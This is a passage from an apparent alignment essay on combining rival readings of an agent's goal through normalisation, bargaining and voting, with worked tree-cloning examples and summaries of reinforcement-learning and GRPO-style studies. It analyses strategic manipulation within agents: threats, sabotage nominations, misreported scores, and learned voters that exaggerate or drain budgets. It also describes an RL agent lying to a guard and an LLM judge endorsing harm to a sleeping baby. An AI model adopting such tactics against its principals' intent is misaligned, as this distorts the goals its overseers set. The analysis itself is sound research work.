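A more thorough defence is to fix the scales over all the decisions the agent might face, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends. Adding an option to today's decision then doesn't change the scales, because they depend on probabilities that the agent settled beforehand. But whoever sets those probabilities can still influence the scales.

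The paper also considers normalising over every conceivable option, which would leave a sponsor no options to add. It rejects this idea partly because many moral theories make the value of an option depend on which others are available. That objection doesn't apply to Trunk, since the mixed method produces the same number of trunks whatever else the agent could have done. But normalising Trunk this way is still a problem, because there is no obvious largest number of trunks to divide by.

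### Harmful nominations

The random-dictator normalisation gives a larger unit, and so less influence, to a reading that does badly under the lottery. The commenter who listed the desirable properties noted that this invites sabotage. If each party can choose which option to enter in the lottery, it may give up a little of its own utility to ruin another party's result and so reduce that party's influence.

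Suppose the agent could clone the grove and also poison twenty living stumps and the soil around them. Trunk scores this option, Poison, at 9.9, Root at −20 and Soil at −30. Clone dominates it. If Trunk's sponsor still enters Poison, Root's unit rises from 5 to 16 and Soil's from 5.8 to 15.8, while Trunk's rises only from 3.4 to 3.45. Clone now has the highest sum, 1.44 against 1.31 for Mixed. Trunk gains two points, although the agent never poisons anything. Two sponsors could also agree to enter the same option because a third reading gives it a very low score.

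The agent could refuse nominations and work out each reading's favourite from its scores. But Trunk's sponsor could then get the same effect as a nomination by raising Poison's reported score from 9.9 to 10.1, which makes Poison Trunk's favourite and protects it from deletion as a dominated option. Trunk gains from this only because the agent uses the random-dictator lottery as a benchmark. If the agent really ran the lottery, it would carry out Poison half the time and Trunk would lose by the lie, but the agent would also have to give up Mixed.

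### Threats

In a Nash bargain, a party also benefits when the others have more to lose from disagreement. Demski gives the example of two people dividing a dollar that neither will get if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 50 cents. Now suppose the first person can destroy 20 dollars of the second person's money at no cost, and will do so if they fail to agree. If the first person gets $x$ dollars, the Nash product is $x(21-x)$, which increases all the way to $x=1$. The first person therefore gets the whole dollar, because the 20 dollars the second person keeps counts as a gain from the agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first person about 95 cents. Demski concludes that both solutions would favour powerful parties willing to make credible threats.

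Readings can gain from threats if their sponsors decide what happens without a deal, as representatives do in a market. Trunk's sponsor would normally spend its half on cloning if there were no deal. If it threatens to use Poison instead, the disagreement scores change from 6.6, 5 and −5.8 to 6.55, −6 and −15.8. The bargain then moves from Mixed to a lottery that clones with probability 0.85, and Trunk's expected score rises from 8 to 9.7. Carrying out the threat would lower Trunk's disagreement score by only 0.05, so the threat is easy to believe.

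Root's sponsor can answer by threatening to sow seed and fell twenty standing trunks, an option that scores −20 for Trunk, 9.9 for Root and −2 for Soil. The disagreement scores are then about −3 for Trunk, −6 for Root and −15.8 for Soil, and the bargain returns to Mixed. But if the sponsors now fail to agree, every reading does worse than if the agent had left the land alone. This can happen in a system whose components really negotiate, but not in an agent that merely calculates the bargain, since the calculation always returns an answer.

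A designer can exclude threats by requiring the disagreement point to be an equilibrium, where each party does what is best for itself given what the others do. Trunk's sponsor would then have to fall back on Clone, because Poison scores 0.1 lower. Demski expects parties to respond by lying about their preferences or changing them, and here a lie of 0.2 points would again be enough. Some game theorists prefer to set the disagreement point at the score each party can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Threats still give an advantage under that rule, because a party that others can hurt badly can guarantee itself very little.

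If inaction is the disagreement point, the sponsors can't influence it, but Soil can veto every action. Maximising a normalised sum instead of bargaining removes the disagreement point. Armstrong suspects that extortion might still work against range normalisation, because the range includes the worst outcome. A sum also does not in itself favour an even division. If two people value money equally and in proportion to its amount, every split of the dollar has the same total, even if one of them gets everything.

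## Learning agents that vote between reward functions

The tactics so far have been calculated from a table of scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 preprint that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman instead let the parties learn their tactics by trial and error. They describe the work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. The experiments are now dated, and most variants had a single training run, which took less than a day on one processor.

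### Trolleys on a grid

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the usual single reward function with one for each moral theory. They wrote the functions by hand, gave each theory a fixed credence, and assumed that the theories' rewards have no common unit.

The agent lives on a small grid, where a trolley moves one square to the right each turn towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander. The scores are:

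| Theory | Turn the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

Utilitarianism counts everybody harmed, while deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. Boosted deontology has the same preferences as deontology but expresses them in larger numbers. With equal credences, an agent that maximises the raw weighted sum of utilitarianism and deontology turns the trolley whenever X is above 2. With boosted deontology, X would have to be above 11, and it never went above 10 in the experiments.

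Ecoffet and Lehman considered drawing a theory at random, which needs no common unit. But an agent that draws on every turn will eventually draw every theory. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 recommends shutting down the internet permanently, the chance of drawing it at least once in a thousand turns is 63%. Drawing once for the agent's whole policy is safer, but many teams might deploy such agents, each with its own draw, and every change to the credences would require a new draw.

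### Nash voting and variance voting

Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Its only connection to Nash bargaining is that both are named after the mathematician John Nash. Nash voting has no disagreement point and no product of gains, and the parties never make an agreement.

Each theory has its own neural network, the voter, which learns to maximise that theory's score. On every turn, each voter casts a vote of any size for or against each action. The program multiplies each vote by its theory's credence, adds up the results for each action, and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the size of each voter's votes from that voter's budget, which has to last for the whole episode, so a voter that has spent its budget has no influence on later turns.

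All voters get the same budget, and the credences scale their votes. Ecoffet and Lehman show that if the credences scaled the budgets instead, splitting a theory into versions could change the winner. Suppose a vote uses up its own square from the budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. The largest votes they can cast are 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If a philosopher splits deontology into two versions with the same preferences in this case and a budget of 0.2 each, their votes add up to 0.89 and deontology wins.

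Variance voting removes the voters' freedom to choose their votes. The program learns a number $Q_i(s,a)$ for each theory $i$, the total score that the theory can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the joint policy afterwards. It divides these numbers by a measure of their spread,

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{E_s[v_i(s)]},$$

where $v_i(s)$ is the variance of theory $i$'s numbers over the actions available in situation $s$, and $E_s$ is the average over the situations that the agent meets. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of $Q_i/\sigma_i$. This is variance normalisation, extended to an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

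Ecoffet and Lehman also derive variance voting from Nash voting. Suppose each voter must submit a rescaled copy of its true $Q$ values, and the square of each vote is deducted from its budget. Adding a constant to all its votes wouldn't change the result, so the voter picks the constant that uses the least budget, which centres the votes on zero. It then enlarges the votes until it has used up its budget, which gives a scale of $1/\sigma_i$. The derivation assumes that the votes do not affect which situations the agent meets, which is a strong assumption because the agent acts on the result.

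### Sensitivity to the stakes

In the single trolley problem, the theory with more credence won under Nash voting whether 2 or 10 people were on the track. Neither voter has any reason to save its budget, because only one decision in the episode matters. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.55 and its voter spends its whole budget voting for doing nothing. The utilitarian voter can close that lead by at most 0.45, whether it votes for turning the trolley, against doing nothing, or both, so doing nothing still wins.

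The result changed when each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with one budget for both and a new random X for the second. If few people were at risk in the first problem, the utilitarian voter could save some of its budget for the second, where more people were likely to be at risk. As a result, the first decision depended somewhat on X, although the boundary between the agent's choices was irregular.

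Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single problem. If each episode is reduced to one choice, the agent turns the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above roughly 0.37 with X at 10, and above roughly 0.84 with X at 2. The stakes affect the vote because $\sigma_i$ is averaged over all episodes, so it is the same for every X. This is an example of broad normalisation. A narrow method would have ignored the stakes, as it did in the choice between careful and careless sowing.

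### Finding a compromise

The double trolley problem adds a middle option. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, turn the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Turn the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

If X is 10, turning the trolley scores eight ninths of the way up utilitarianism's range and three quarters of the way up deontology's. Nash bargaining with equal credences and worst scores as the disagreement point would pick it. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent using Nash voting always pushed the man or did nothing instead, depending on which theory had more credence, however small its lead.

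The tree example would probably have the same result. Trunk has half the weight, so its voter could secure at least a tie for Clone whatever the voters for Root and Soil did. With a weight of 0.51 it would win outright, as it could by exaggerating under range normalisation. In Nash voting, the voters learn to exaggerate during training, without anyone designing them to.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the voters' knowledge of their opponents was partly to blame. In another experiment, they randomly assigned each voter to utilitarianism, deontology or altered deontology during training, so neither could be sure what it was voting against. Altered deontology is not a serious moral theory and was included only to create this uncertainty. When they then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. This agrees with the theory of tactical reports,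 in which voters have more reason to vote honestly when they don't know the other parties.

Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. It did not need uncertainty about opponents to do this, because its votes are always rescaled copies of the true scores.

### The doomsday option

In another version of the single trolley problem, the agent could also set off a disaster:

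| Theory | Turn the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the agent never chose it. But under variance voting, adding doomsday made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously turned the trolley. Doomsday increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, just as Fell did with Trunk's scores. If each episode is again reduced to one choice and X is 10, the credence that utilitarianism needs rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Nash voting gave the same results with and without the extra option, since a voter does not need to vote against an action that nobody supports.

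Ecoffet and Lehman explain the contrast using the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a voting rule without chance must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options. They prove that variance voting respects unanimous preferences once training has settled, and speculate that Nash voting does the reverse, ignoring irrelevant options but sometimes rejecting an option that every theory prefers.

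### Forecasts that assume control

In another version, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie is neutral under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is a small wrong and the push is a much larger one. Under deontology, lying and then not pushing is worse than doing nothing, and under utilitarianism it is no better.

The agent often lied without pushing when Ecoffet and Lehman trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates an action's value by assuming the best possible action will follow. The utilitarian scores therefore gave the lie full credit for a push that deontology would prevent on the next turn. Researchers call this the illusion of control. Ecoffet and Lehman then switched to SARSA, which learns each theory's scores from the actions the agent really takes next. With SARSA, the agent rarely lied without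 pushing, and they attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

An agent with several readings of its goal needs the same remedy. Suppose cloning a grove takes two steps, stripping the topsoil and then raising shoots. If the Trunk scores are calculated as if the shoots will follow, they may favour stripping the soil. Root and Soil may then win the second decision, and the grove ends up with neither shoots nor topsoil.

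### Unstable training

Nash voting was often unstable. In several experiments, the boundary between the agent's choices kept moving throughout training, so Ecoffet and Lehman published the plot that they judged closest to the equilibrium instead of the last one. With two double trolley problems in a row, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. Charging the square of each vote made the instability worse. It produced some compromises in the double trolley problem but also the pointless lie to the guard, and they attributed both to instability.

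Variance voting was unstable only in the guard problem, where it oscillated around an equilibrium. But Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which it can never settle. Two theories have equal credence and opposite preferences about which of two places the agent should go to. Whichever place the agent goes to, the theory that favours that place has more at stake in the next decision. This increases the theory's spread and so reduces its influence, which makes the agent prefer the other place. The same then happens to the other theory, so the agent switches back.

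Broad units rule out cycles only if the agent fixes the list of decisions in advance, but here the list consists of the situations its own policy leads to. An agent that visited each place half the time would be in equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might learn such a policy, but they did not test it.

They also did not test a worry about Nash voting's budgets. A voter might learn to steer the agent into situations that are very dangerous by another theory's standards, so that the other theory's voter uses its whole budget to avoid them. The first voter could then win the remaining decisions with little of its own budget. In the tree example, the voter for Trunk might keep supporting Poison in early woods to drain Root's budget, then get the agent to clone the later ones. The support for Poison would work like a threat, and the agent might never poison anything.

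### What carries over to readings of a goal

The findings about voting rules require only several weighted utility functions with no common unit, so they should also apply to rival readings of one goal. However, they are based on two or three functions and a handful of options, which is weak evidence for what a capable agent would do.

Other parts of the set-up have no counterpart after a change of world model. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote each reward function themselves, knew every object on the grid, and could train for ten million steps before the agent's choices mattered. An agent with a new world model must first work out the possible readings of its goal. It also has no record of situations in which they differ, so it cannot compute $\sigma_i$ from experience. It could simulate such situations in the new model, but the units would then depend on the program that generated them, and the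 agent would need another rule for deciding what to do in the meantime.

The fixed credences are less of an obstacle, because the program varied them during training and a designer could therefore change them later without retraining the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open how an agent might revise its own credences.

### Weights that depend on the situation

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets the weight given to a theory vary with the circumstances and with the action under consideration. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of scarce insulin or a patient. The insulin will save more people if a military blockade continues, but the robot has too little computing power to forecast reliably whether it will. The paper contains definitions, proofs and worked examples, but no trained system.

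For each action and theory, a contextual factor between 0 and 1 measures how well the theory handles the situation. One rule multiplies the original credence by the factors and rescales the results to sum to 1. The other uses the smallest of the credence and the factors instead of their product. In the example below, the factor is 0.1 for every evaluation that depends on a difficult forecast. Two-level utilitarianism follows simple rules where it has them. Its rule about saving lives covers the right room and needs no forecast, so its factor there is 1.

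| Theory | Original credence | Score, left room | Score, right room | Adjusted credence, left | Adjusted credence, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |

The weighted sums are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with both of their rules for adjusting credences. They don't regard it as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female ones, although most of its largest departments admitted a larger share of women. This happened because women applied more often to departments that were hard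 to get into.

The comparison seems to count against them, because the figures for each department are the better guide to whether the departments favoured men, and each theory's figures favour the left room. The result also depends once again on where each theory's zero is set, because the weights now differ between options. Adding 2 to both act-utilitarian scores doesn't change that theory's preferences, but it changes the sums to 3.4 for the left room and 2.87 for the right.

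The same could happen to an agent that changes its weights on the readings from option to option. Suppose a careless version of Mixed scores 7, 6 and −5, one point worse than Mixed on every reading. If the agent moves a tenth of the total weight from Trunk to Soil when it evaluates Mixed, perhaps because it can predict soil damage well there, Mixed scores 5.2 and the careless version 5.4. The agent would do better to put doubts about a forecast into the expected scores and keep the weights for doubts about the goal.

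Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish between combining moral considerations, combining possibilities under uncertainty, and combining different people's views. They argue that collecting people's preferences doesn't avoid the moral choice, because somebody must still decide whose views count and how to combine them. Designers who train an agent to vote make a similar choice, less visibly, when they set the vote costs and budgets.

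### Language models as judges

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their theories' scores by hand, which is impractical in a complicated environment. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) had a language model produce the scores. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge each action from five moral perspectives, combined the five judgements into one reward, and used that reward to retrain an agent that could already do its basic task. A penalty kept the agent from straying too far from its original behaviour.

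The researchers tested four ways of combining the judgements, each over 50 episodes: a majority vote, the highest of the five values, the plain average, and an engineering method for merging sensor readings that gives less weight to a sensor that conflicts with the rest. In one task, a robot had to fetch milk across a grid of 64 squares, calming crying babies and avoiding sleeping ones. In the other, a car had to avoid collisions and rescue trapped grandmothers without changing lanes too often. The sensor method met most of these side goals best, except for limiting lane changes. The highest-value rule performed similarly on the milk task, but a reward the researchers wrote by hand did better there than all four methods.

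These results measure how closely each rule reproduced goals that the researchers had chosen, not whether it was fair to the five perspectives. The sensor method would also work badly in the tree example, because Soil disagrees with Trunk and Root about almost everything and would lose weight for that reason alone, whatever credence the designer had given it. The scores were flawed too, since the model sometimes identified a sleeping baby and noted that waking it was wrong, then recommended moving onto the baby's square because that square was closer to the milk.

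### Separate normalisation in language-model training

Variance normalisation is now also used to train language models, for reasons unrelated to moral uncertainty. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces each answer according to how far its reward lies above the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, instead normalises each reward within the group and then adds them.

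Their method did better in most of the comparisons. Over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 32.8% accuracy at using software tools, against 30.2% for adding the rewards first, and 80.7% of its answers were correctly formatted, against 76.3%. On competition mathematics with a reward for brevity, another model of that size solved 29.4% of the problems with their method and 23.1% with adding first, and their method also produced fewer answers over the length limit. Before training, that model solved 29.8%, but more than 90% of its answers were over the limit.

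*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the same method to train a model that searches for information, and *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to optimise molecules for several properties at once. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, argues that adding the rewards before normalising them loses information, because answers with the same total get the same signal however they trade one reward against another. That is true, but normalising first also combines the rewards into one number, so it treats other pairs of answers as equal. It changes the rate at which one reward trades against another, and the new rate differs from question to question.

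This is the narrow approach to normalisation, applied to a handful of answers at a time. If one answer in 16 is correct, its normalised score for correctness is 3.75, and if eight are correct, each gets 0.97. A reward counts for more when success is rare, whatever its weight. That may be useful in training, because a rare success is worth learning from. With readings of a goal, however, how much each reading counts would depend on which options were compared.

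When Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of brevity from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers on the competition problems changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share rose clearly only when the weight of brevity was 0.25. They explain that brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so a model can quickly learn to write short answers even if the reward for doing so is small. Even after normalisation, a reward's influence over a learning agent is therefore not proportional to its weight, because it also depends on how easily the agent can satisfy that reward.

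Their remedy was to give the brevity reward only for correct answers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the same problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changes in the weight now had more predictable effects. This method comes close to ranking the rewards, much as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority instead of assigning them credences. A ranking needs no common unit, but if Trunk came first in the tree example, the agent would clone, and Root's scores would matter only when two options produced the same number of trunks.

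## Whether readings are parties or guesses at one intention

Philosophers turned to bargaining, parliaments and normalised sums because rival moral theories seem to have no common unit. Two such theories may have been written centuries apart by people who agreed about very little. Trunk, Root and Soil, by contrast, are all attempts to translate one utility function, and the person who wrote it meant something by it. If the readings are guesses at what that person meant, the agent may already have the unit that those rules are designed to do without, and it may be able to find out which guess is right.

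### A unit made of solitary trees

In the old model, an oak standing alone in a field was one tree. In the new model it is one trunk on one root system in one patch of living soil, so it still counts as one tree under every reading. It is an anchor outcome, which has the same score under every reading because the old model described it unambiguously.

Two anchor outcomes of unequal value fix the readings' scales relative to one another. Let $x$ be one solitary oak, $y$ ten of them, and $U$ the old utility function. Any reading $u_i$ that carries the old goal over faithfully has $u_i(x)=U(x)$ and $u_i(y)=U(y)$. Now try to replace $u_i$ by $a\,u_i+b$, with $a$ positive, while keeping both agreements:

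$$a\,U(x)+b=U(x), \qquad a\,U(y)+b=U(y).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $a\,(U(y)-U(x))=U(y)-U(x)$. Since $U(x)$ and $U(y)$ differ, $a$ must be 1 and $b$ must be 0, so nobody can stretch or shift one reading on its own. The scale of $U$ remains arbitrary, but changing it changes all the readings together and does not affect the order of the weighted sums. One anchor would not be enough, because any value of $a$ satisfies the first equation if $b=U(x)(1-a)$.

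So the raw weighted sum, which ranked Mixed first with 6.4 points, needs no statistical normalisation if one point on each reading is the value of a solitary oak. Further anchors then test the readings. Once two oaks have fixed a reading's scale, the scale can't be adjusted to match a third outcome, so a reading that misses that outcome is not a faithful translation.

Moral philosophers have tried the same device. According to the survey in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jacob Ross looks for two possibilities that a pair of theories do not dispute and uses the gap between them as the unit, while Christian Tarsney looks for a source of value on which the theories agree, such as pleasure. Tarsney argued more generally in the earlier *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) that the content of the theories, including the claims that justify their values, should settle how to compare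 and combine them. It is often doubtful whether two moral theories agree on anything in the required sense, but readings of a goal must agree on the anchors to count as readings of that goal.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, explains why it matters whether value functions share an origin by comparing two people who are unsure whether to eat fish. Extani* takes one function from a blog post by Peter Singer and another from a manuscript by W. D. Ross, and has no reason to think that a point on one is worth a point on the other. Inti builds both hypotheses herself. She first assumes that animal suffering hardly matters, and gives eating the fish 1, avoiding it −1 and a neutral act 0. Keeping the same unit, she then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish still scores −1, since missing the meal is as frustrating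 as before, but eating it now scores −6. With equal credence in each hypothesis, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she avoids the fish.

Inti has two anchors, the neutral act and the missed meal. Aboodi does not regard agreement on these anchors as essential, because the comparison is justified by Inti's having held one unit in mind throughout. An agent that derives every reading from its old utility function is in Inti's position. An agent that takes Trunk from a programmer's notes and Soil from a component trained on forestry reports is closer to Extani*, and it should check that both readings give a solitary oak the same score before adding their scores together.

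It also matters which outcomes serve as anchors. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, describes someone who has valued human welfare 10,000 times as highly as animal welfare and now suspects that the two are equal. He could believe that animals are worth 10,000 times more than he thought or that humans are worth 10,000 times less, and these are different theories. On the book's figures for a choice between chicken and a vegetarian meal, he should eat the chicken only if his credence in the first theory is below 0.9%. If he is considering the second theory instead, he should eat it unless his credence in that theory is above 98.9%.

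The same thing can happen with trees. Suppose the old model counted forty trees in an aspen grove that has forty trunks and one root system. If one root system is worth one oak, the old model overrated the grove fortyfold. If the grove instead stays at forty points under Root, every oak is worth forty as well. All the Root scores are then multiplied by 40, and Seed beats Mixed by 161.8 to 115.6. Oaks are the better anchors because the old model was right about them, whereas in the grove it confused the number of trunks with the number of root systems. An agent whose designers had only seen aspens could not use that argument.

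### Stakes that really differ

Fixing the unit has a drawback. Suppose the agent learns that its machines compact the soil far beyond the planted ground, so that cloning destroys 1,000 patches of soil life instead of ten, sowing destroys 200, and the mixed method destroys 400. An agent that uses the weighted sum now leaves the land alone.

The agent did the same earlier, with the same sums, when a programmer recorded soil life in a unit a hundred times smaller. The anchors distinguish the two cases. After the change of unit, a solitary oak would score 100 on Soil and 1 on the other readings, so the agent could correct the error. If the machines really do a hundred times more damage, the oak scores 1 on every reading and there is nothing to correct. Range and variance normalisation choose Mixed in both cases because they use only the scores of the options, so they would discard what the agent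 had learned about the soil.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make this criticism of statistical methods in general. They recommend variance normalisation for theories that cannot be compared, but they argue that no such method shows how theories do compare. Suppose one utilitarian theory counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, with an animal worth half a human. The outcomes are an empty world, a world of 100 people, and a world of 100 people and 800 animals. The natural scores are 0, 100 and 100 on the humans-only theory and 0, 100 and 500 on the other. Equalising the ranges turns the second set into 0, 20 and 100, so each person is worth a fifth as much merely because animals count too. The empty world and the world of 100 people are anchors, and equalising the ranges means the theories no longer assign the same difference in value between them.

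The second example is Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, then his own happiness. Less seems to be at stake for him at every step. If the ranges are always equal, each loss inflates the value of whatever he still cares about, so the stakes stay at full size until he loses his last belief, when they vanish. A reading of a goal can also have little at stake. Suppose one reading counts only trees over a thousand years old, and the agent's options change the chance of saving one such tree by at most one percentage point. On the common scale this reading has 0.01 points at stake, but normalising would give it as much at stake as Trunk.

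A designer may still dislike the result for Soil, because a strained reading has stopped all work. With stakes a hundred times larger, Soil needs a weight of only about 3.2% to do this. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend such results by pointing out that expected utility theory has the same problem with ordinary risks. Plant replies with two cases in which the safe option saves one life. In the first, the alternative is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, the alternative is certain to convert somebody to a religion on which a conversion is worth a billion lives, and the person choosing thinks the religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Under the weighted sum, each alternative is worth a thousand lives. Plant thinks it is not a mistake to take the gamble in the first case, but it is a mistake to choose the conversion in the second, where the person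 is certain to get something that very probably has no value.

The soil case resembles the conversion case, since the agent is sure about the damage and unsure whether it counts. But these cases differ from a gamble less than Plant's argument requires. Whether souls exist is a question of fact, as is whether a gamble will succeed. If the Soil reading is a guess about what the designers meant, whether it is true is also a question of fact, so there is less reason to discount it than to discount a remote moral theory.

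De Blanc's way of translating goals limits how much the stakes can differ between readings. Each translated score is an average of old scores, so it cannot be above the highest or below the lowest. In the corridor, the old scores were 0 and 1, so every map gives scores from 0 to 1. If the old forest model ran from 0 to 100 trees, a reading with a weight of 0.1 can shift the gap between two options by at most ten points.

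This ceiling does not make the stakes equal, since ten points would still cancel the 6.4 by which Mixed beats leaving the land alone. It also caps the score of plans that exceed anything in the old model. Carpet, with its 10,000 shoots, could score no more than 100, so the agent would gain nothing by growing more than a hundred trees. Somebody who asked for more trees probably did not mean that. Trunk has no such ceiling because it is a plain count and extrapolates beyond the old function.

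The averaging also shows what it means to be unsure between several maps $\phi_i$, with weights $w_i$, from new states $s$ to old states $t$:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_t \phi_i(t\mid s)\,U(t)=\sum_t \Big(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(t\mid s)\Big)U(t).$$

The left-hand side is the weighted sum of the readings, and the right-hand side is the translation produced by a single map, the average of all the maps. Doubt about which map is right therefore has the same effect as doubt about which old state a new state corresponds to, and no bargaining is involved. De Blanc suggests that in practice a programmer would write one utility function and have it translated into many possible models before switching the agent on, so all the translations would take their unit from that function.

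### When no anchor survives

Suppose the agent discovers that fungal threads join the roots and soil of every tree in the country, including solitary oaks. On one way of counting, there has only ever been one root system. Bare rock still scores 0 on every reading, but this single anchor supplies a common zero without a unit. More anchors with the same value would not supply a unit either. In the corridor, if the goal had been to stand on the second square, both ends would have scored 0 and neither would have helped to fix a scale.

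De Blanc's formula would still produce comparable scores here, but the comparison would depend entirely on the probabilities in the maps. A vague map, which spreads each new state over many old ones, brings the scores closer together. If it spreads every new state evenly over all the old ones, the translated goal gives every outcome the same score. A vague reading would therefore lose influence, and it is hard to see why vagueness should mean that less is at stake.

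A reading that combines two others can sometimes provide a rate for comparing them. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Abel, who does not know whether pleasure has value, or accomplishment, or both. He knows how he would weigh them if both had value, and it seems reasonable for him to use that rate to compare the theory that values only pleasure with the theory that values only accomplishment. A designer who thinks that trunks and root systems might both matter could supply a rate for Trunk and Root in the same way. But in a companion example, Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment could not be weighed against each other even if both had value, and no method should force an exchange rate on her.

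The agent may also need only a rough unit. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* proposes giving an outcome a range of scores where a theory does not determine a precise one, just as the latitude of Chile is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. In the tree example, with the other units as they are, Mixed stays ahead as long as a point of Soil is worth less than four points in the table. It also stays ahead if a root system is worth between a fifth of a trunk and one and a half trunks. A designer who is confident of these limits does not need to set the units more precisely.

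With no limits, very little follows. The same paper concludes that for theories that merely rank outcomes, the usable decision rules would generally forbid only dominated options. The tree example has no dominated options, so the agent could choose any option. A rule that gives the readings equal influence would at least determine a choice, but it needs a justification.

### Fairness between guesses

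Ted Lockhart thought of range normalisation as "fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to counting every voter's vote equally. Voters can demand fairness because they have claims on one another, but a guess has no claim on anybody. A doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia because she probably has it is not being unfair to the other possible diagnoses. Plant complains that under the weighted sum "one small part of you" can bully the rest. But if Soil is a guess about what the designers meant, the agent is taking a precaution in case the guess is right, and no part of it is bullying another.

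Equal treatment could instead follow from ignorance. Write the true value of option $o$ on reading $i$ as $m_i\,u_i(o)/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the range of the reading's scores and $m_i$ is the unknown size of that range in some common unit. The expected value of the option is

$$\sum_i w_i\,E[m_i]\,\frac{u_i(o)}{N_i},$$

where $E[m_i]$ is the size that the agent would expect if reading $i$ were right. If the agent has no reason to expect more to be at stake on one reading than on another, all the $E[m_i]$ are equal, and the expected value ranks the options exactly as the range-normalised sum does. The argument works equally well with the standard deviation as $N_i$, so it cannot choose between range and variance. It also stops working when the agent learns something about the sizes, for example from a solitary oak. This supports MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's policy of normalising only theories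 that cannot be compared, without any appeal to fairness.

A designer might also limit the influence of a reading with enormous numbers because these are often a sign of a bad translation. That seems sensible, but it supports a limit that depends on how often translations go wrong, which would give the readings equal influence only by coincidence.

Fairness matters if there are people behind the readings. Suppose that a committee wrote the goal, and that the timber merchant on it meant trunks, the botanist meant root systems and the soil scientist meant soil. Soil's weight of 0.1 is then the soil scientist's share of the decision, rather than a 10% chance that Soil is the right reading, and an agent that ignores it wrongs her. Compromises, lotteries and separate budgets then serve their ordinary purpose of treating the parties fairly. But the parties are the committee members, and each of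 them cares about more than how trees are counted. The soil scientist might gladly accept Mixed in return for a promise about drainage, which the Soil reading cannot represent.

The two views also differ about dividing resources. Plant points out that even somebody with no moral doubts may spread money over several causes if each becomes less effective as it gets more, and distinguishes this from spreading money because of moral doubt. An agent that treats its readings as guesses has only the first reason to divide its budget. If returns do not diminish, it should plant every wood by the mixed method, whereas an internal market whose representatives failed to make a deal would divide the budget between cloning, sowing and doing nothing.

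### Asking the designers

The difference between treating readings as parties and treating them as guesses is greatest when the designers can say what they meant. Suppose asking them has no drawbacks, they will correctly name the reading they meant, and the agent will then do what is best on that reading. Before they answer, the agent gives Trunk a probability of 0.5, Root 0.4 and Soil 0.1.

| Plan | Trunk | Root | Soil |
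|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, scored by delegates with fixed wishes | 6.6 | 5 | −5.8 |
| Mixed, without asking | 8 | 7 | −4 |
| Ask, scored on the assumption that the reading is right | 10 | 10 | 0 |

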